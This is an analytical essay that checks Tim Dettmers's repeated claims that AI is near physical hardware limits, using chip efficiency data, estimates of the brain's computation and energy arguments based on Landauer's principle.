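A claim that AI is close to a physical limit usually combines some correct physics with an unstated assumption about design, cost or demand. Six questions help separate the physics from the assumption. Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run AI models on less hardware, has made such a claim three times since 2015. He is partly right that one kind of chip improvement is slowing. But he names no law of physics that would stop training runs from growing by 2027, and even if growth stopped completely, that would not prove his conclusion about general intelligence.

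### Six questions

1. Which quantity does the limit apply to? "Computing power" can mean operations per joule, per dollar, per chip or per training run. Clock rates stopped rising about twenty years ago, but operations per chip kept growing.
2. Which law or technology sets the limit, and under which assumptions? A way around a limit usually starts with an assumption that turns out to be avoidable.
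3. What is the headroom, in matching units? Comparing Rubin's 4-bit efficiency with the CMOS limit for 16-bit operations gives a headroom of 15 to 19. Comparing it with the 4-bit limit gives 240 to 310.
4. At what rate does growth use up the headroom? A thousandfold headroom lasts four years if the quantity grows fivefold a year, and 27 years if it doubles every 2.7 years.
5. What could substitute for the limited quantity? More electricity can make up for inefficient chips, and better training methods can make up for less computation.
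6. What would people observe if the claim were true, but not if it were false?

The last question has a mathematical form. If E is a piece of evidence, then

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E if the limit is near) / P(E if it is far away).

An observation can fit a claim well and still be very weak evidence for it, if it is almost as likely when the claim is false. Suppose someone thinks a limit is as likely to be near as far, so the odds are 1 to 1. If rising chip prices have a 90% chance of occurring near the limit and an 80% chance far from it, seeing them raises the odds that the limit is near to only about 1.1 to 1. An observation with a 50% chance near the limit and a 5% chance far from it would raise the odds to 10 to 1. These percentages are invented for illustration.

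### Evidence that a limit is near

The most familiar sign of a nearby physical limit is that progress stalls while spending rises. Clock rates stalled after 2004, although chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to raise them and kept investing in new factories. A stall without rising investment is weaker evidence, because companies may have lost interest in improving that measure. Slow growth in the 32-bit speed of AI chips is therefore little evidence of a physical limit.

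Rival designs may also converge on the same value, which is stronger evidence of a physical limit if the rivals work independently. AI chips are a poor test because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those designed by Nvidia, AMD and Google. If all three companies' chips stopped improving at the same number of operations per joule, the cause could be TSMC's process. A similar plateau in chips that compute with light or inside their memory would be more convincing.

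Noise allows a more direct test, because physicists can calculate its minimum in advance. If a camera pixel's readings vary only as much as the formula for photon noise predicts, better electronics would hardly help. This test doesn't require a record of past progress, so it works even for a new device. But the calculated minimum depends on assumptions about the light. LIGO, for example, uses squeezed light to reduce noise below the level the usual formula predicts.

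For large training runs, the best evidence would be utilisation that falls with scale as a model predicts. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, utilisation on H100s starts to drop at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and beyond that, ten times as many chips should cut it roughly in half. A drop at the predicted scale and rate would support their explanation, but one at a few thousand chips would more likely come from poor software. No training run with a public compute estimate has been large enough to test this.

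### Evidence that says little

High prices and shortages occur whenever demand grows faster than factory capacity, as happened with memory chips in 2026. Permits can also hold back construction. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that follows the chip industry, calls a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to the expansion of US data centres in 2028. A government can impose or lift such a freeze without any change in physics or technology.

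Slowing progress on a benchmark is weak evidence that AI is close to a physical limit. A model that scores 90% on a test can gain at most ten more points, however much it improves. Mistakes in the test's answer key can stop scores from rising before they reach 100%. Researchers can learn more by moving to a harder test or by measuring how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed score.

A company may pause a training run because of a safety problem, a software fault, a lack of money or a better plan, all of which can happen far from any physical limit. A pause is evidence that a limit is near only if the company publishes measurements showing, for example, that extra chips had stopped adding speed.

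Diminishing returns alone don't show that a limit is near, because under the scaling law they occur at every model size. With the 2022 exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute for small and large models alike.

### Dettmers's forecast of 2015

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, Dettmers (2015) estimated that the human brain performs at least 1.075 × 10²¹ operations a second, and argued that computers were unlikely to match it soon. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on HPCG, a benchmark that tests memory and networks as well as arithmetic. That speed would have to double 21 times to reach the brain estimate.

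Dettmers gave three dates, depending on the growth rate: 2037 under Moore's law, 2053 at the average growth rate of the previous 60 years, and 2078 with a doubling every three years. He thought the last was the most realistic and that even a date after 2100 was possible. The first date is a mistake, because it requires a doubling almost every year. With the two-year doubling usually called Moore's law, 21 doublings would take until 2057.

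He expected slow growth mostly because of technology and cost. Network bandwidth doubled only about every three years, and memory bandwidth barely grew. The top supercomputer already drew 24 megawatts, and a chip factory cost $9 billion. He expected electron tunnelling to become a problem in 2016 or 2017, and progress to slow from around 2025 because transistors would be only a few atoms wide.

Whether this forecast has failed depends on the unit. Measured by the HPCG benchmark, it is roughly on track. The record speed in June 2025 was 17.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 times the 2015 figure. That is a doubling about every two years. At that pace, a supercomputer would reach the brain estimate around 2057.

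For AI training, the forecast was far too pessimistic. Dettmers expected deep learning to run more slowly than HPCG because it needs so much communication. But Llama 3.1 405B's training run averaged 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 11,000 times the 2015 benchmark figure. Colossus 2, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, peaks at about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it would do 6 × 10²⁰, more than half the brain estimate.

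The results differ because HPCG uses 64-bit numbers and accesses memory irregularly, while AI training multiplies large matrices of numbers with fewer bits. Developers also built much larger machines, such as Colossus 2, which has about 40 times the power of the 2015 supercomputer. Dettmers was right that data movement would limit HPCG, but he assumed it would limit deep learning even more.

### The estimate for the brain

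The forecast also depends on the figure of 10²¹, which Steven Byrnes disputed in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* (2021). He broke the calculation down as follows:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10²¹.

The first two factors are the number of neurons and the number of time steps per second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses, the junctions where it receives signals, and 250 branches that carry those signals to the cell body. The two remaining fives represent the five most recent time steps, once for the synapses and once for the branches.

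Byrnes objects that the formula multiplies numbers that should be added. It requires a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, even though most synapses aren't on any given branch. A simulation could process each synapse once and then combine the results branch by branch, which takes 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million. The simulation could also keep a running record of the neuron's state, which removes most of the factor of 25 for past time steps. Most synapses are silent at any moment, which saves roughly another factor of ten.

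Together, these changes lower the figure by a factor of about 50,000. Byrnes warns against treating the result as his own estimate of the brain's computation, since he was only checking Dettmers's calculation. In December 2025 he added a note that he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

Landauer's principle provides an independent check, which a reader raised with Dettmers in the comments under the 2015 essay. At body temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 10²¹ operations per second erased ten bits, as in Forethought's estimate for computers, the brain would release at least 32 watts, but it uses about 20. The figure could therefore be the computation needed to simulate a brain on a conventional computer, but it is probably not the number of such operations the brain itself performs.

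As another reader notes under Byrnes's post, simulating the brain is only one way to get human-level ability, so even a correct estimate of the computation it takes is an upper bound on what is needed. Dettmers's conclusion requires a lower bound. He argues that evolution has optimised the brain so thoroughly that people are unlikely to find a method that needs much less computation. That is a reason to doubt that such a method exists, but evolution also had to build brains from living cells, on a limited diet.

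### "Within a couple of years"

About five years after the essay, Dettmers made a stronger claim in an online comment. He wrote that human-level AI would be physically impossible with classical computers, and listed several limits: the size of atoms, the heat a surface can shed, errors in printing small structures, the speed of light and the slower speed of larger on-chip memories. He expected computers to reach all of them "within a couple of years". He thought two more orders of magnitude of "capability" were realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking.

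The list mixes different kinds of limits. The speed of light is a limit set by physical law. The size of atoms also comes from physics, but it limits how densely transistors can fit in one layer, and manufacturers can stack several layers. The limits from heat per area and printing errors depend on the technology.

The claim is hard to test because Dettmers did not define capability. If he meant training compute, two orders of magnitude was too low, because Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had five years earlier. But in the same comment he allowed another one or two orders of magnitude for designs such as mixture-of-experts models. If the two allowances are meant to be combined, the total is three to four orders of magnitude, and the increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is within that range. If he meant operations per joule, Rubin is less than three times as efficient in 16-bit arithmetic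 as the A100 of 2020, so chips have achieved little of the predicted gain.

The date is easier to judge. Clusters have grown much larger since the comment, and chips have kept improving, though more slowly on some measures. No boundary on the list has stopped AI training yet.

### The argument of December 2025

Dettmers returned to the subject in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do most of what people can. He argued that AI training had one or perhaps two years of growth left before further improvement became physically infeasible.

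He mainly argues that useful computation requires moving data, and that data movement improves more slowly than arithmetic. Processors keep a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and larger, slower memories further away. These on-chip memories all use the same technology, but signals take longer to reach the larger ones. As transistors get smaller, arithmetic units shrink faster than memory does, so memory takes up a growing share of the chip.

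This is broadly right, and the memory wall supports it. But Dettmers overstates the problem when he says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. The delay in a bare wire does grow that way, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length. But chipmakers break long wires into shorter sections with amplifiers, which makes the delay roughly proportional to distance. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length even without amplifiers.

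He also writes that a chip capable of 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, would be easy to make but useless, because memory couldn't supply data fast enough. At Rubin's peak 4-bit efficiency, that much arithmetic would draw 530 to 670 kilowatts, hundreds of times what Rubin uses. Only a chip near the estimated CMOS limit could do it with about 2 kilowatts. Heat from the arithmetic would therefore limit such a chip long before memory did.

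Dettmers also says that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, special units for matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

He argues that steady performance gains need exponentially more resources, but that costs used to rise only roughly linearly because GPUs were improving exponentially. Without better GPUs, he concludes, costs must rise exponentially, which soon becomes impossible.

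The history does not fit that account. Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, which was already rising exponentially while GPUs improved. Slower chip progress makes the next increase in compute more expensive, but it does not turn a linear cost into an exponential one.

Judged by the six questions, the essay's main weakness is that it gives no headroom. Dettmers names a quantity, performance per cost, and a technology, but no maximum value that chips are supposed to be approaching. Cost is also not a physical quantity. It includes profits, research and the price of memory, and a comment under Byrnes's post points out that experience and larger factories can make a technology cheaper even after the device itself has stopped improving. Dettmers's date may still be about right, because money and electricity could slow the growth of training runs within a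 few years, but those would be supply limits rather than physical ones.

### Fu's reply

A week later, Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level software for AI chips at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that hardware has real constraints but argues that developers use existing chips inefficiently. Large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often reach only about 20% of peak speed, and finished models often run at less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could raise performance another tenfold. Fu adds that the models available at the time had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet show what newer hardware could do.

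Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* puts the same model's utilisation at about 37% rather than 20%, probably because the two figures use different definitions of peak speed. DeepSeek-V3's developers did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which their chips run twice as fast as 16-bit, so 37% of the 16-bit peak is about 18% of the 8-bit peak.

At 20% utilisation, perfect software could speed up training at most fivefold, and real software would achieve less. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doubles Rubin's peak, which brings the maximum gain to the factor of ten. That would cover 1.4 years of fivefold annual growth, or 2.5 years of 2.5-fold growth. So even if Fu is entirely right, better use of chips would delay a hardware limit by only a couple of years.

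Low utilisation also partly supports Dettmers. When a model writes text for a single user, the memory wall keeps the chip's arithmetic units idle most of the time, and software can reduce that idle time but not remove it. To find out how much of Fu's headroom is real, engineers would need to measure how much of the idle time comes from waiting for memory and how much from poor scheduling or slow code.

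The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) brought the two researchers together in January. Its summary presents their disagreement in the same terms, with Dettmers stressing memory movement and Fu stressing unused performance. But both consider AI agents already useful for real work.

### What the chips show

Comparing chips released since 2017 partly tests the claim that GPUs have stopped improving. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout so that shorter number formats do not inflate the gains. The last column divides arithmetic speed by the rate at which the chip can read 16-bit values from memory. A lower value means a better balance between the two.

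| Nvidia chip | Operations per joule | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Operations per number read |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 | 280 |
| A100 (2020) | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 | 400 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.35 | 590 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 22 | 360 |

Energy efficiency has risen four- to fivefold since the V100. That chip already had 16-bit arithmetic, matrix units and high-bandwidth memory, so adding those features cannot explain the gain. But progress has slowed. Efficiency grew by about 23% a year from the V100 to the A100 and 34% from the A100 to the H100, but only 5 to 12% from the H100 to Rubin. This slowdown is the best evidence in Dettmers's favour, though it is not conclusive, because efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic rose by 28 to 36% a year.

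Memory speed has improved more than Dettmers's argument suggests, though he did expect some further progress in high-bandwidth memory. Rubin reads data 6.6 times as fast as the H100, while its 16-bit arithmetic is only four times as fast. Memory did fall further behind 8-bit arithmetic, with operations per number read rising from 590 to about 800, but the rise would have been much larger if memory had stopped improving.

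Performance per cost is harder to check. A V100 sold for roughly $10,000 and an H100 for about $30,000 in 2023. Since the H100 is eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, it delivered about 2.6 times as many operations per dollar. If chip price is the right measure of cost, this contradicts the claim that performance per cost peaked in 2018. Nvidia doesn't publish a list price for Rubin, and a high price might only show that Nvidia's profit had risen.

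Dettmers gave scaling two years, until December 2027. Data centre construction has not slowed so far. SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts under construction and expects about 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. This shows that a larger build-out is physically possible, though not that larger models will be worth the money.

A better test would compare how many operations the next two generations of chips from several companies do per joule and per dollar of manufacturing cost, in a fixed number format. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, a chip released in 2028 would do about 1.7 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as Rubin. A gain close to that would be strong evidence against Dettmers's claim. Gains of less than 10% per generation at every company, despite rising research budgets, would be strong evidence that present chip technology is near its limit.

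### From hardware to general intelligence

Even if GPUs stopped improving tomorrow, AGI could still be possible. To conclude that it is impossible, one would also have to show that more chips and electricity cannot replace better chips, and that better methods cannot replace more computation.

Dettmers tries to supply the missing step about methods by arguing that the transformer is close to physically optimal. It computes locally and gathers information from further away, which he believes are the two things any efficient design has to do. He doesn't calculate how well an optimal design would perform, so we can't measure how much room for improvement is left. DeepSeek recently matched its own model with a third or less of the active parameters, which also suggests that large gains remain.

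His essay contains evidence against this step too. Dettmers says that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have matched the best models without huge resources, and that they might overtake larger companies by innovating in ways other than scale. If so, models could still improve after hardware reaches its limit.

Dettmers also defines AGI differently in different texts. In the comment from around 2020, he required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. Under a looser standard, where AI only has to solve problems better than people on average, he largely agreed with another forecaster who expected AGI. In 2025 he also required economically useful physical work. He argued that robots would have limited impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, factories are already automated, and many remaining tasks are not worth automating. These claims are about data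 and economics, and faster chips would hardly affect them.

A pessimistic view of AGI is also compatible with rapid adoption of AI. In January 2026, Dettmers wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that people who did not learn to use them would be left behind.

### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued instead in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) that the brain is close to the best energy efficiency physics allows for a conventional computer. If he is right, future AI systems could not do much more brain-like computation per joule than the brain does.

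Estimates of how much the brain computes are too uncertain for a comparison with the brain to show whether AI is close to physical limits. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, divided by the brain's 20 watts, gives 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The Landauer-based figure for 8-bit operations is 7,000 to 70 million times higher, so the brain looks far from that limit. The top of the brain's range is close to the estimated CMOS limit for 4-bit operations, while the bottom is about a thirtieth of Rubin's 4-bit efficiency.

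Cannell's argument relies on two energy requirements that the simplest Landauer calculation leaves out. A reliable switch needs an energy barrier well above k_BT, so he assumed an energy of around one electronvolt, which is 55 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. He also argued that brains and chips use most of their energy to move signals. In his model, a wire is a row of tiny cells that each lose some energy when they pass a bit to the next, so the energy needed to send a signal grows in proportion to distance.

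Real brains and chips behave roughly like this. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal, has to recharge its membrane along its whole length, and Dettmers told a reader that the pumps that do this recharging use over 80% of a neuron's energy. A wire in a present-day chip loses about 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre each time it charges and discharges.

If every nanometre of wire had to release at least the Landauer minimum, a wire would use at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre, 1/34 of what a chip's wire uses. Cannell and his critics disagree about whether such a bound is a law of physics. His critics answered that electrical cables can carry bits over long distances with much less energy than his model requires.

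Optical fibre is an even clearer counterexample to the supposed bound. Good fibre loses half its light in about 15 kilometres. If a receiver at that distance needs 1,000 infrared photons per bit, the sender has to launch 2,000, which carry 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Spread over 15 kilometres, that is 1.7 × 10⁻²³ joules per millimetre, more than a hundred million times below the bound. This excludes losses in the laser and the receiver, which do not grow with distance.

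Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, and charging a wire gradually (adiabatically) can reduce the energy lost in it. The energy used per millimetre is therefore a technological limit for small wires that are charged abruptly.

It could still be a severe limit for brains and chips. A light guide usually has to be at least a few hundred nanometres wide, and each end needs a device to convert the signal. For billions of connections shorter than a millimetre, those devices could take more space and energy than the wires they replace. Slow charging reduces speed and requires extra hardware. Cannell may be right that the brain is efficient for a dense network of slow, warm cells with tiny fibres, but that doesn't show that every possible computer faces the same limit.

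A limit on efficiency would not cap total ability either. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site can supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts, as much as the brains of 52 million people use. An AI system that needed a thousand times as much power as a human brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which many companies could afford.

Dettmers also thinks that human intelligence is at a physical boundary, but for another reason. He argues that a pregnant woman could not absorb enough nutrients to support larger brains for both herself and her child. Even if that is correct, the limit comes from human digestion and does not apply to data centres, which run on electricity.

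### Are the limits too distant to matter?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped estimate the CMOS limit, have argued almost the opposite. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), they asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at roughly 30% a year. In response to the objection that the laws of physics would prevent this, they argued that the relevant limits are too far away to stop such growth this century.

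The existence of a physical limit does not show that AI is close to it. A finite planet cannot support endless growth, but that does not rule out several decades of very fast growth. People use only about one six-thousandth as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the sun, and today's chips are millions of times less efficient than the limit estimated from Landauer's principle.

The weak point is that fast growth uses up even a large headroom quickly. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with the economy, it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs after

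ln 6,000 / ln 1.3 ≈ 33 years.

Waste heat could equal 1% of absorbed sunlight after less than 16 years if the energy came from nuclear power or fossil fuels. So explosive growth could begin this century, and limits set by physical law could still end it before 2100. The economy could grow for longer if each dollar of output needed less energy, but anyone who assumes this has to state how fast that energy use would fall and how low it could go.

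Distant limits set by physical law also don't rule out nearer obstacles, such as a shortage of electrical transformers or a plateau in silicon chip progress. Erdil and Besiroglu recognised part of this problem by leaving physical bottlenecks in production as one of the main open questions.
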